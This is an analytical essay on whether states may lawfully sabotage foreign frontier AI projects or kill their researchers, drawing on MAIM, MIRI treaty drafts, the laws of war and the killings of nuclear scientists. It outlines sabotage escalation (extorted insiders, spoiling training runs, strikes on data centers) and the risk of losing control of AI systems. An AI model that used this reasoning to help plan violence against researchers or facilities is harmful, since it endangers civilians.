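# Whether AI researchers and civilian data centers are legitimate targets of preventive coercion

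## The proposals to stop foreign AI projects and the rules on who may be attacked

Preventive coercion is force, sabotage or pressure that a state uses to stop a feared danger before it becomes imminent. In the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program, and in 1981 Israel bombed the unfinished Osirak reactor in Iraq. Since 2023 several writers have extended the idea to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the projects that build them. Some expect states to sabotage or strike foreign AI projects, and others have drafted treaties that would allow it.

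The proposals address the danger of superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state might use sole possession of one to dominate every other state, or might lose control of one and endanger everyone, including its own citizens. Developers produce today's frontier models in training runs, each of which uses many thousands of specialized chips in large data centers to train a single model.

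A government's intelligence service might report that a company in a rival state will soon begin a training run that could produce such a system, at a time when talks have made no progress. Officials who want to stop the run could target the company's staff, a few hundred researchers and engineers who live in ordinary neighborhoods and have never served in the military. They could also target the buildings that hold the chips, where other customers may also keep their data, or the power plant that supplies those buildings and perhaps a nearby town. Whether the government may carry out an attack is a separate question from whether the attack would work, and the answer can differ for the engineers, the chips and the power plant.

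### What the proposals would have states attack

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, brought the idea of stopping foreign AI projects by force to a wide public in March 2023. In his TIME essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he asked for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, he wanted the governments inside it to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He does not call for attacks on the people who work in data centers. In notes added over the next two days, he acknowledged that enforcing a treaty may mean sanctions that starve families or a war that kills people outright. He also wanted governments to accept some risk of nuclear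 retaliation, though he rejected any first use of nuclear weapons.

Two years later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicted such sabotage and advised states on how to organize it. It argues that every great power will act against a rival that nears superintelligence, and it calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Its ladder of escalation begins with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, such as interference that makes a newly trained model perform poorly. Next come open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that serve them, and then physical strikes on the same sites, which the paper considers "likely unnecessary". At the top of the ladder, a state attacks many data centers at once or threatens assets unrelated to AI.

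In their chapter on deterrence, Hendrycks and colleagues include coercion of people as well as attacks on machines. States might gather intelligence on the work of a developer's scientists, and they might use "well-placed or extorted insiders" to damage a project from within. When Hendrycks and colleagues describe physical force against an AI project, the targets are data centers and power plants. They do not specify which other assets a state might threaten at the top of the escalation ladder.

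MIRI has turned Yudkowsky's demand into treaty language. The fullest draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would begin with the United States and China and then admit other states. In MIRI's *Summary* (2026), Article XII recognizes a right to conduct "narrow, targeted cyber and military operations against facilities developing ASI" (artificial superintelligence). States would first have to exhaust the alternatives, except in an emergency, and would have to end the operations once the forbidden work stopped. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) concede in the conference version that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

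The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, has a separate draft. Its *Article XII* allows a party to sabotage AI development with cyber operations, seize chip clusters, disable particular facilities or take "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware". The party should normally try sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. Of all these measures, only visa bans plainly apply to individuals.

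None of these authors proposes force against researchers, but none explicitly rules it out. The list of permitted measures in the book-site draft is open-ended, and the article containing it mentions civilians only where parties promise to minimize collateral harm. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a MIRI research agenda, describes a world in which states restrain each other by threatening sabotage, and it leaves the methods of sabotage for further research.

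The reasoning in the treaty drafts also creates pressure to target people as well as equipment. MIRI would restrict certain research as well as large training runs, because better algorithms reduce the hardware that a dangerous system needs. A state can destroy chips from the air, but not a training method that a few dozen people know. The more of the danger lies in knowledge, the less an attacker achieves by hitting hardware alone, and the more tempting it becomes to target the staff.

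The facilities could be modest, too. Under MIRI's terms, any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, must move to a monitored site. That much hardware cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory owns about that amount. Training with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations would be illegal, although by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with over ten times that amount. A hidden cluster alone would not justify force, since a state would need credible evidence of an attempt to develop ASI. But the target could be a campus building where people are doing work that was legal a few years earlier.

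*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) repeats the airstrike proposal as a last resort for states that enforce a ban, and rejects private violence altogether. Yudkowsky's practical argument against attacking individuals is that stopping one researcher, executive or company would not change where AI is heading, because many people are searching for the next advance and somebody else would find it a few months later. He addresses this to would-be vigilantes, but it would also apply to a government considering killing a handful of leading scientists. Because the argument assumes that researchers can be replaced, it gives an attacker no reason to spare a team he believes to be irreplaceable. The protection of civilians in wartime, by contrast, does not depend on how useful their deaths would be.

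### The rules on targets and on civilian deaths

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how force is used once an armed conflict exists. Its main written rules on targets are in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. China and Russia are parties to the Protocol. The United States is not, but it accepts the basic targeting rules as customary law.

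*Discrimination*, which lawyers call distinction, is the duty to aim attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A gunner who can reach both an enemy artillery battery and a crowded market may fire only on the battery, even if shelling the market would do more to break the enemy's will. A building or other object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage.

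*Noncombatant immunity* is the protection of civilians from deliberate attack. It corresponds to the gunner's duty. A farmer who sells grain to the army and hopes it wins keeps his immunity. If he picks up a rifle and joins the fighting, he loses it for as long as he takes a direct part in hostilities. Lawyers dispute where direct participation begins, and researchers' immunity depends heavily on the answer.

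*Incidental harm* is harm to civilians or civilian objects that an attacker foresees but does not aim at. If a pilot bombs a railway bridge that carries troop trains, knowing that the blast will probably kill the family in the cottage beside it, the family's deaths are incidental harm because the pilot is aiming at the bridge.

*Proportionality* limits such deaths. An attacker may not proceed if the incidental harm he expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage he anticipates. A commander may not kill one sniper on a roof by bringing down an apartment block with forty families in the cellar. If the block housed the headquarters of an enemy offensive, he might lawfully accept some civilian deaths. No treaty specifies how many deaths are excessive, and honest officers can disagree about the same case.

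The book-site draft is looser on this point. It requires parties to minimize harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". A commander could comply by choosing the least harmful way to destroy a data center, however many people that would kill, whereas the rule of proportionality might require him to call off the attack. An Executive Council would review each action, but possibly only after people had died. States that signed would still have to obey the law of armed conflict.

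### Aiming at a person and foreseeing a death

The idea of incidental harm depends on a difference between aiming at someone and foreseeing that he will die. A common test is to imagine that the victims had been elsewhere. If the family by the bridge had gone away for the weekend, the pilot's mission would have succeeded just as well. But if an agent puts a bomb under a scientist's car and the scientist takes the train that day, the agent has failed, because he meant to kill the scientist.

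Israel's government said it chose a Sunday for the Osirak raid because it expected the foreign experts at the site to be away. The bombs were meant for the reactor, but by the usual count they killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian.

Two strikes on a data center can look the same from outside but have different aims. If the attacker strikes at night to destroy the chips, and foresees that a few technicians and guards will die, their deaths are incidental. If he waits until the company's best engineers are visiting, so that the rival loses its expertise as well as its hardware, he is aiming at the engineers, and the fact that he also damages the building does not excuse that. Many frontier researchers work in offices far from the chips they use, so an ordinary strike mostly endangers the people who run, guard and repair the site.

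An attacker might try to blur the distinction between intended and foreseen harm by claiming that he aims only at the knowledge in a researcher's head and merely foresees her death. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Some effects are so close to what a person intends that he cannot sensibly claim not to intend them, but nobody has a formula for how close is too close. The car bomb is still a clear case of intended killing, because the attacker eliminates the researcher's knowledge by killing her. An attacker who is certain that the night guard will die still does not aim at him, but he must count that death in full when he judges proportionality.

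### Whether to use force, and how

Debates about AI sabotage tend to conflate three questions: whether a state may use force at all, whom or what it may target, and how much incidental harm it may cause. The first falls mainly under the United Nations Charter, and the other two fall under the law of armed conflict. A government can therefore use force lawfully under the Charter and still commit war crimes.

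Advocates of preventive action argue almost entirely about whether a state may resort to force. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) make the fullest case in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could invent new weapons so quickly that it might undo nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not rely on a promise of peaceful use, so they would see the project as an imminent threat to their existence, and sabotaging it would be self-defense. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words describe the bid for total dominance, and that a threat to disrupt such a bid can be "proportionate and justifiable".

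The legal difficulty is that the threat may not be imminent. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept defense against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer accept it against a power that a rival may acquire later. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that fully automated AI research would take months to years to reach superintelligence, to show that rivals would have time to intervene. But the more time there is, the harder it is to call the threat imminent. They could answer that states should be allowed to act at the last real chance to prevent a disaster, which may come well before the disaster. The book-site draft similarly bases a right of "pre-emptive" self-defense on the scale and speed of the danger. Precedent gives these arguments limited support. Yudkowsky cites the raid on Osirak, which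 the UN Security Council unanimously condemned as a violation of the Charter.

Hendrycks and Khoja use "proportionate" differently from a commander judging an attack in war. They weigh the sabotage as a whole against the threat that provokes it, while a commander weighs the civilian harm from one attack against the military advantage of that attack. A campaign of sabotage could therefore be proportionate to the prospect of superintelligence and still include a strike that kills far too many people for what it gains.

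If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a race to superintelligence amounts to an act of war, the threatened state may respond with force, but the legal status of the company's engineers does not change. The rules on targets and incidental harm are the same for the aggressor and the defender. Under the preamble to Additional Protocol I, states must apply them regardless of the origin of the conflict or the causes the parties claim to serve. The reason is practical, since both sides in a war usually believe they are defending themselves. If civilians were immune only when their government had the better cause, each side would feel free to kill the other's civilians. Some moral philosophers reject this symmetry and argue that a person responsible for an unjust threat can lose moral protection, but their argument does not change the law.

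Because the same rules apply to both sides, striking first also exposes the attacker. After a missile strike on its data center, the rival may look for military objectives on the attacker's territory, possibly including data centers. The attacker's AI staff then depend on the same immunity from attack as the people it bombed.

### The first attack

The law of armed conflict applies even without a declaration of war. Under Article 2 of the Geneva Conventions of 1949, it covers any armed conflict between two states that have joined the conventions, even if one of them denies that a state of war exists. In 1995 the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that an armed conflict exists whenever states resort to armed force against each other. Under this prevailing view, one air raid is enough. A minority of lawyers would require fighting of some intensity, which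 would leave a single raid subject to the stricter peacetime rules on killing.

A government that climbs the escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore moves from espionage, which is not armed conflict, to missile strikes, which are. Cyberattacks fall in between. Most lawyers would treat a cyber operation that wrecked a power plant much like a bombing, but they disagree about one that only spoils a training run. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world of mutual sabotage threats.

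A preventive strike thus starts an armed conflict and brings the law of armed conflict into force. The crew must obey the rules on targets from the first bomb, even though their countries were not at war when they took off. Calling the strike something else does not change this. Parties to the book-site draft would agree not to regard each other's "Protective Actions" as aggression, but that promise could not bind a country that had refused to sign, which is the case Yudkowsky began with. The promise also could not prevent an armed conflict from existing, because that depends on what the armed forces do.

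An attack on a data center changes the legal protection of the civilians who work there. In peacetime, a foreign government that killed a technician could not justify her death by military advantage. Once the first missile is launched, she is still a civilian and nobody may target her. But if her building counts as a military objective, the attacker may strike it even if it foresees her death, provided that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers have noted how odd it is that the attack itself reduces her protection when she has done nothing different. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee took the position that a state which kills people through an act of aggression violates their right to life, even if its forces follow the rules of war.

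An employee of an AI project is in more danger if an attack comes as a surprise. Civilians in a long war learn to keep away from barracks and bridges, and governments have time to move them. An attacker must warn civilians of an attack that may affect them if circumstances permit, but they seldom do in a raid that depends on surprise. Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* defends state force on the ground that people can predict and avoid it. The proposals would make force somewhat more predictable. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make their ladder of escalation clear in advance, and the treaty drafts normally put sanctions and other pressure before force. But most of these signals pass between governments, and an employee may never learn of them or may not believe them. Under the book-site draft, the public explanation may come after the strike, "as soon as security permits",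 and the attacker may skip the earlier steps in an emergency.

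## The killing of nuclear scientists and what it achieved

No government is known to have killed AI researchers to slow a rival's project. The closest evidence of what such killings can do comes from cases involving nuclear weapons and missile scientists, which go back to the Second World War. In most of these cases nobody has proved who was responsible, but in June 2025 Israel announced that it had killed a group of Iranian scientists and explained why.

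### From Heisenberg to Gerald Bull

In the autumn of 1942 the physicist Victor Weisskopf feared that Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, was building an atomic bomb for Hitler. After talking to his colleague Hans Bethe, he wrote to Robert Oppenheimer, who led theoretical work on the American bomb, and proposed kidnapping Heisenberg in Switzerland. *Nuclear Scientists as Assassination Targets* (2012), by the former US nuclear security official William Tobey, retells the story from Thomas Powers's book *Heisenberg's War*. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished an updated version of the article in 2020.

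American and British officials ignored the proposal until Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 with a sketch that Heisenberg had given him. Oppenheimer assured General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, that the sketch, most likely of a reactor, did not show a workable weapon. Groves decided to act anyway. By February 1944 officers of the OSS, the wartime American intelligence service, were planning to seize Heisenberg in Switzerland, parachute with him into the Mediterranean and meet a submarine there. They planned to kill him if the Germans were about to catch them.

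The officers could not find Heisenberg and gave up the plan. When he came to Zurich to lecture in December 1944, the OSS sent Moe Berg, a former major-league baseball catcher, with a pistol and orders to put him out of action if Heisenberg indicated that a German bomb was close. The decision was apparently Berg's alone. He heard nothing alarming in the lecture, and at a dinner later that week Heisenberg lamented that Germany was losing the war, so Berg let him live. Bethe said in 1993 that the kidnapping idea "made no sense" by 1944, because the Allies already knew that little was going on in the German bomb program.

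The British had already tried to kill weapons staff in large numbers, and nobody disputes that intent. On the night of 17 August 1943, nearly 600 bombers attacked Peenemünde, the research station on the Baltic where Germany was developing the V-2 rocket. One of their main aiming points was the housing estate where the scientists and engineers lived with their families. The raid killed Walter Thiel, who led work on the rocket's engine, but Wernher von Braun and most of the senior staff survived. Many bombs hit a camp for foreign laborers, killing at least 500 of them, far more than the number of Germans killed. Most estimates put the V-2's delay at around two months, but nobody can say how much of it was due to the deaths rather than the wrecked buildings and the move of production underground.

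In 1962 Israel began targeting German rocket specialists working for Egypt. Tobey cites the historians Ian Black and Benny Morris, who report that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, killed Heinz Krug, the head of a company that bought missile parts for Egypt. It also tried to kill Hans Kleinwächter, an electronics expert. The campaign, Operation Damocles, reportedly included threats to other specialists. Most of the Germans left Egypt over the next few years, but West Germany was also offering them jobs at home, so it is hard to tell how much fear contributed to their leaving.

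Two later deaths remain unsolved. In June 1980 Yahia el-Meshad, an Egyptian who led Iraq's nuclear program, was beaten to death in a Paris hotel room. Many writers blame the Mossad, but the police never identified a killer. Israel still feared the program enough to bomb the Osirak reactor a year later. In 1990 a gunman shot Gerald Bull, a Canadian artillery engineer who was building a giant gun for Iraq, outside his apartment in Brussels. The killer left $20,000 in Bull's pocket, and the police ruled out robbery. Of all these victims Bull was perhaps the hardest to replace, and Iraq never finished the gun. But British customs officers seized sections of its barrel within weeks, and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait that summer would probably have ended the project anyway.

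### The killings in Iran

Tobey lists four deaths in Iran between 2007 and 2011. The nuclear physicist Ardeshir Hassanpour, the first to die, may have been killed in an industrial accident involving gas. The other three were killed in attacks. In January 2010 a bomb on a motorbike killed Masoud Ali-Mohammadi, a physics professor. That November a bomb killed the nuclear engineer Majid Shahriari, and a separate blast wounded his colleague Fereydoun Abbasi. In July 2011 two gunmen shot Darioush Rezaeinejad. Iran variously blamed Israel, the United States and Britain, and all three denied it. Another bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, who worked at the Natanz enrichment plant, in January 2012.

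In November 2020 a remote-controlled machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's effort to design a nuclear weapon. Israel did not claim responsibility at the time. *Killing the 'brain trust'* (Mekhennet, Strobel and colleagues, 2026), an investigation by the *Washington Post* and the television program *Frontline*, attributes his death and the earlier car bombings to Israel, which until then had always kept such operations deniable.

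Israel gave up deniability on 13 June 2025, when its weapons began hitting scientists' homes in Tehran in the opening minutes of a 12-day war. Israeli analysts had listed Iran's 100 most important nuclear scientists and cut the list to about a dozen. *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2025) quotes an Israeli military statement that called the dead "key factors in the development of Iranian nuclear weapons". Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by the Millennium Post, that Israel had killed the scientists for their personal part in producing a weapon, not because they knew physics. He also said that they "basically had everything in their mind", which suggests that Israel wanted to destroy their knowledge as well as stop their work.

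Iran denies that it ever had a nuclear weapons program. According to Mekhennet and colleagues, the CIA had gathered intelligence since 2023 that Iranian researchers were exploring quicker ways to build a bomb if their leaders asked for one. Neither the CIA nor the Mossad believed Iran had begun to build one.

Counts of the scientists who died in June 2025 differ. The Israeli military named nine at first and eventually eleven, while Zarka said at least 14. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, reaches 19 in *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* by adding eight people from Iranian media reports to Israel's eleven. It found no evidence tying any of the eight to the weapons program. One was the wife of a scientist on Israel's list. Another was an AI researcher who died after an explosion in a building across from his home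 and may not have been a target. Eleven is therefore the best-supported count of the scientists Israel meant to kill.

Because Israel attacked the scientists at home, it also killed people around them. Mekhennet and colleagues, with the investigative group Bellingcat, verified 71 civilian casualties in five strikes aimed at scientists. One strike, on an apartment building, killed ten civilians, including a two-month-old baby. Another was aimed at Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber, who was out, and killed his 17-year-old son. On the last day of the war, Israel killed Seddighi Saber at a relative's house, where he had gone for the mourning ceremony. That strike also killed 15 civilians, four of them minors. Israeli officials said they had tried to minimize civilian deaths. Lawyers disagree about whether the scientists had lost their civilian protection, and the philosopher Tamar Meisels has defended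 some killings of nuclear scientists on moral grounds.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and Israel killed more people linked to Iran's nuclear program. Salem and Shalev (2026), in *Before winding down the war*, reported for CNN that the first strikes killed Jabal Amelian, chairman of SPND, the defense ministry organization that Fakhrizadeh had founded and that Western governments suspect of weapons research. A later strike killed nine people, including Ali Fouladvand, SPND's head of research. They also describe the funeral of Mohammad Reza Kia, a young nuclear scientist whose mother said he had died in an attack. They could find little about him beyond a few research papers and a period of doctoral study. They do not give a total for the number of scientists killed in the war.

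An Israeli security source told Salem and Shalev that the targets included laboratory staff, libraries, archives and "the ranks that could replace them". The usual objection to killing a few leading scientists is that others will take over their work, but an attacker who accepts this may give up or may decide to kill the potential replacements too.

### How much delay the killings bought

Tobey argues that killing scientists can delay a nuclear weapons program but cannot stop one. Such a program involves hundreds of key people, and a country with enough scientists to attempt it can almost certainly survive the loss of several. He thinks even the Manhattan Project would very likely have found a replacement for Groves.

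The attacker also has to know whom to kill. The scientist who contributed most in the past may not have the skills for the next problem, and as a program matures, engineers or the technicians who run the machines can matter more than famous physicists. Several Manhattan Project scientists had studied with Heisenberg but still overestimated his role in Germany's nuclear program.

Tobey also expects killings to damage inspections and diplomacy. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) need to know who does what in a nuclear program and to interview those people. A government can refuse on the ground that naming its scientists endangers them. Abbasi made a similar complaint in 2011, after recovering from the bombing and becoming head of Iran's atomic energy organization. He said his dead colleagues' names had appeared in sanctions documents, and he demanded that the IAEA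 "clear its name". The staff of a threatened program will also guard its secrets more closely, and its government may retaliate.

Later events support much of this. Agahi (2026) recounts in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?* that after Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to enrich uranium to 20 percent, use more advanced centrifuges and restrict some monitoring unless it got relief from sanctions. In June 2025 Iran's Guardian Council approved a bill to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) noted that the bill included a demand for respect for the security of nuclear scientists as well as nuclear sites. Both times Iran moved to give inspectors less access, though the killings were not the only cause, since Iran wanted sanctions lifted in 2020 and had just lost its main enrichment plants in 2025.

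Tobey accepts that a government may still count delay as a victory if diplomacy has failed and it fears for its survival. Killing scientists in secret may also provoke less retaliation than an air raid, although Israel gave up that advantage in 2025. Tobey thinks a prudent state would consider such killings only if it had solid evidence of a covert weapons program, faced a threat to its existence that deterrence could not contain, and saw no credible chance of a diplomatic solution.

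The Institute for Science and International Security makes the best case that the killings of June 2025 did more damage than the earlier ones. It identifies nine of the eleven men on Israel's list as veterans of the Amad Plan, the weapons project that Iran officially ended in 2003. Six were experts in explosives or in setting them off at many points at once. Four knew how to build a neutron initiator, the device at the center of a bomb that starts the chain reaction. The institute argues that in such a secretive program, perhaps only a few people knew how the parts were supposed to work together.

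Israel also destroyed a copy of the program's archive, threatened a much larger group of scientists over social media and offered rewards to informants. It wanted anyone who considered joining the program to fear both an attack and betrayal by a colleague. The president of Shahid Beheshti University, which lost five scientists, insisted that Iran could fill the gap but conceded that it would take time.

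The same men had also spent much of their careers teaching. Their average age was 60, and ten of the eleven had held university posts. The institute describes the departments that Abbasi and his colleagues built as a recruiting pool for the secret programs. *Iran nakon izraelskih atentata preostale nuklearne naučnike premjestio na sigurne lokacije*, an article in the Bosnian newspaper Avaz, cites a report in *The Telegraph* that Iran had given every key scientist at least one deputy. That claim came from Israeli experts, who had no obvious reason to play down what the killings had achieved. Iran had also moved most of the surviving scientists out of their homes, some to safe houses in Tehran and others to the north.

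Nobody has measured the effect of the deaths separately from that of the bombing. Before June 2025, US intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and afterwards they raised the estimate to between nine months and a year. By May 2026, after more strikes and more killings, the estimate had not changed, according to *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, a Reuters report published by Ynet. This is partly because American strikes focused on conventional forces and Iran's highly enriched uranium survived. Still, the estimate would probably have risen if the deaths of more scientists had crippled the program.

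David Albright, who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, told Reuters that "know-how certainly can be destroyed", and that the killings made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. An estimate of the time needed to build a weapon could miss this damage. In Iran International's *Top nuclear expert rejects claim Iran emerged stronger from war* (2026), he estimates that Iran would need a year or more, with a lower chance of success than before.

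Other specialists doubt that Iran has lost so much. Nicole Grajewski of Sciences Po in Paris told Salem and Shalev that Iran still has the uranium and the knowledge for a simple bomb, and could theoretically build one within one to two years. Ephraim Asculai, who worked for more than four decades at the Israel Atomic Energy Commission, says in Israel National News' *The threat from Isfahan* that Iran has "all the personnel required and all the knowledge". He is not certain that the military damage will delay Iran by more than another two or three years.

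These estimates are compatible with a real loss of expertise, but none shows that the killings achieved much beyond what the bombing did. The value of the delay also depended on how Israel and the United States could use it. Mekhennet and colleagues found that the June 2025 attacks had ended the chance of a diplomatic agreement for the time being, and eight months later the two governments were at war with Iran again.

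Agahi draws a different lesson from the survival of expertise. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and its partners paid for civilian research so that former Soviet weapons scientists could earn a living from their knowledge and would have less reason to sell their skills.

### Whether it would work against an AI project

More people have the relevant skills in AI than in nuclear weapons design. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000 contributors, though only a fraction of them would be key people in Tobey's sense. DeepSeek, a much smaller Chinese company, listed about 200 in its R1 report the same year. Iran could not openly recruit experts in neutron initiators from abroad, and at least three of the eleven men had gone to Russia for their doctorates. An AI company can hire people who have already trained large models for a competitor.

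Ordinary staff turnover gives a rough idea of how well companies cope with losing researchers. In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. By 2023 all eight had left the company, and Google went on to build Gemini. Resignations disrupt a company less than killings would, because people who resign can hand over their work and their colleagues do not fear for their lives. But the episode is evidence against the idea that a leading company depends on a handful of individuals.

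AI companies sometimes behave as if progress depended on particular researchers. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers pay worth more than $100 million. But a company might pay that much to get a result a few months earlier, even if it expected its other staff to reach the same result eventually. That would fit Yudkowsky's view that somebody else would soon make the same discovery.

Much of the knowledge is also public. DeepSeek published R1's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and an account of how it trained the model. Killing its staff afterwards could not have undone either disclosure. American companies tend to disclose less, and OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size and training method. Staff who run large experiments also learn things they never write down. A government project that kept its methods from all but a few people would be more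 like Iran's, and Albright's argument would have more force there. Fear of sabotage could push a government toward that kind of secrecy.

AI systems now do part of AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so the figure is a company's estimate of its own product. If it is roughly right, more of a project could continue after losing its staff, provided the chips kept running. That would weaken the case for attacking people and strengthen the case for attacking hardware.

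Israel's answer to the problem that scientists can be replaced is to kill their replacements as well. That would be even harder with AI researchers, because the people who could take over from them include students, academics and employees of rival companies in many countries, including the attacker's own.

The argument for targeting people is strongest if a short delay could decide a race. A two-month delay made little difference to the V-2, but it might let a state that was two months behind in AI overtake its rival. This reasoning applies only to a state that wants to build superintelligence first. If it wants nobody to build superintelligence, delaying one project does not slow the others. Automation could also make the remaining staff harder to replace, because a few people might direct work that once occupied hundreds.

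Those same people would probably be the ones checking what the AI systems were doing. Losing an expert in a weapons program makes it less likely that the bomb will work. But if an attack killed AI developers and left the data center intact, the project might carry on and its system might keep working, with fewer people left who understood it or could tell when to shut it down. That would increase the risk of the developers losing control of the system.

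## AI researchers under the law, in peace and in war

A government could lawfully kill a rival's AI researchers only in narrow circumstances, even if doing so would slow the rival's project. The law protects almost everyone in peacetime, but during an armed conflict, civilians who join in the fighting lose that protection.

### Killing a researcher in peacetime

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids states from taking anyone's life arbitrarily. The United States, Israel and Iran have all ratified it. China has signed but not ratified it, though most lawyers think the ban on arbitrary killing binds every state as customary law.

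The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, said in its 2018 comment on the right to life that officers may use potentially lethal force only when it is strictly necessary to protect life or prevent serious injury from an imminent threat. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, wrote in 2014 that "imminent" should mean a matter of seconds, not hours.

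Courts have applied a similar standard even to suspected bombers. In March 1988, British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army, believing they were about to set off a car bomb by remote control. The three were unarmed and had no detonator. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed they had to fire. It still found a violation of the right to life, by ten votes to nine, partly because the authorities had let the suspects into Gibraltar when they could have arrested them at the border.

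A researcher at her desk poses no imminent threat. Even if her model eventually proved catastrophic, training it might take months, and her managers would still have to decide whether to use it. Until then, her own government could arrest her or cut off the power. A foreign government that fears her work usually cannot do either, and her own government may be paying for the project. The foreign government therefore has fewer options than a police force, but that does not make the threat imminent.

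States disagree about whether the covenant binds a government outside its own territory. The United States has long argued that it does not, but the Human Rights Committee rejects that view. In 2021 the European Court, applying its own treaty, held Russia responsible for killing Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian intelligence officer poisoned in London. Agents who kill a scientist in another country also commit murder under that country's law. By this standard, the car bombings of Iranian scientists between 2010 and 2012 were unlawful, unless the state behind them was already in an armed conflict with Iran.

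Private attackers have no legal authority to harm AI staff in peace or in war. Criminal law lets a person use force to defend others only against an imminent threat, and a civilian who takes up arms on his own in wartime can be prosecuted. In April 2026, prosecutors allege, a 20-year-old Texan threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then threatened to burn down the company's headquarters and kill everyone inside. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) cites court documents in which he wrote of "our impending extinction" from AI. He pleaded not guilty to eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder (Courthouse News, *Suspect in OpenAI CEO's home attack pleads not guilty to state charges*). His lawyer has called the case "a property crime at best" and says he was suffering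 from acute psychosis. A judge set his preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). Four days before the San Francisco attack, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a local data center, and left a note reading "No Data Centers".

### When a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities

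Human rights law still applies in an armed conflict, but the law of armed conflict then largely determines which killings are arbitrary. Lawyers disagree about when these wartime rules began to apply in June 2025. Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor at Notre Dame, told Mekay (*Airstrikes on Iran*, 2025) that an armed conflict requires an exchange of organized fighting, and that there was none when Israel attacked Iran on 13 June. If she is right, the scientists killed in the opening minutes had full peacetime protection, whether or not their work amounted to taking part in hostilities. In *Beyond the Reactor* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), Aaron Dumont and Kai Budelmann of Ruhr University Bochum take the more common view that the wartime rules apply from the first shot. The rest of the dispute assumes that those rules applied from the start of the attack.

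In war, an enemy may target members of the armed forces, other than medics and chaplains, at any time and whatever their duties, unless they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Civilians lose their protection only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", in the words of Additional Protocol I. During that time, an attacker may target them and need not count their deaths when judging proportionality.

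No treaty defines direct participation in hostilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the Geneva Conventions, met with experts over five years to settle the term's meaning. The experts could not agree on several points, so the ICRC published its own guidance in 2009. The guidance does not bind states, but most lawyers start from its three conditions, all of which a civilian's conduct must meet to count as direct participation.

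*Threshold of harm* requires that the act be likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects. The harm does not have to occur.

*Direct causation* requires the act to cause the harm in one step, or to be an integral part of a specific, coordinated military operation that does so.

*Belligerent nexus* requires that the act be designed to cause the harm in support of one party to the conflict and to the detriment of another.

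A shopkeeper who watches a road and radios the position of an enemy column to nearby gunners meets all three conditions, even though she never uses a weapon. If she bakes bread for the gunners, she helps them fight but does not directly harm the enemy. If she robs an enemy supply truck to sell its contents, she directly harms the enemy's forces, but there is no belligerent nexus because she does it for money and not to help either side.

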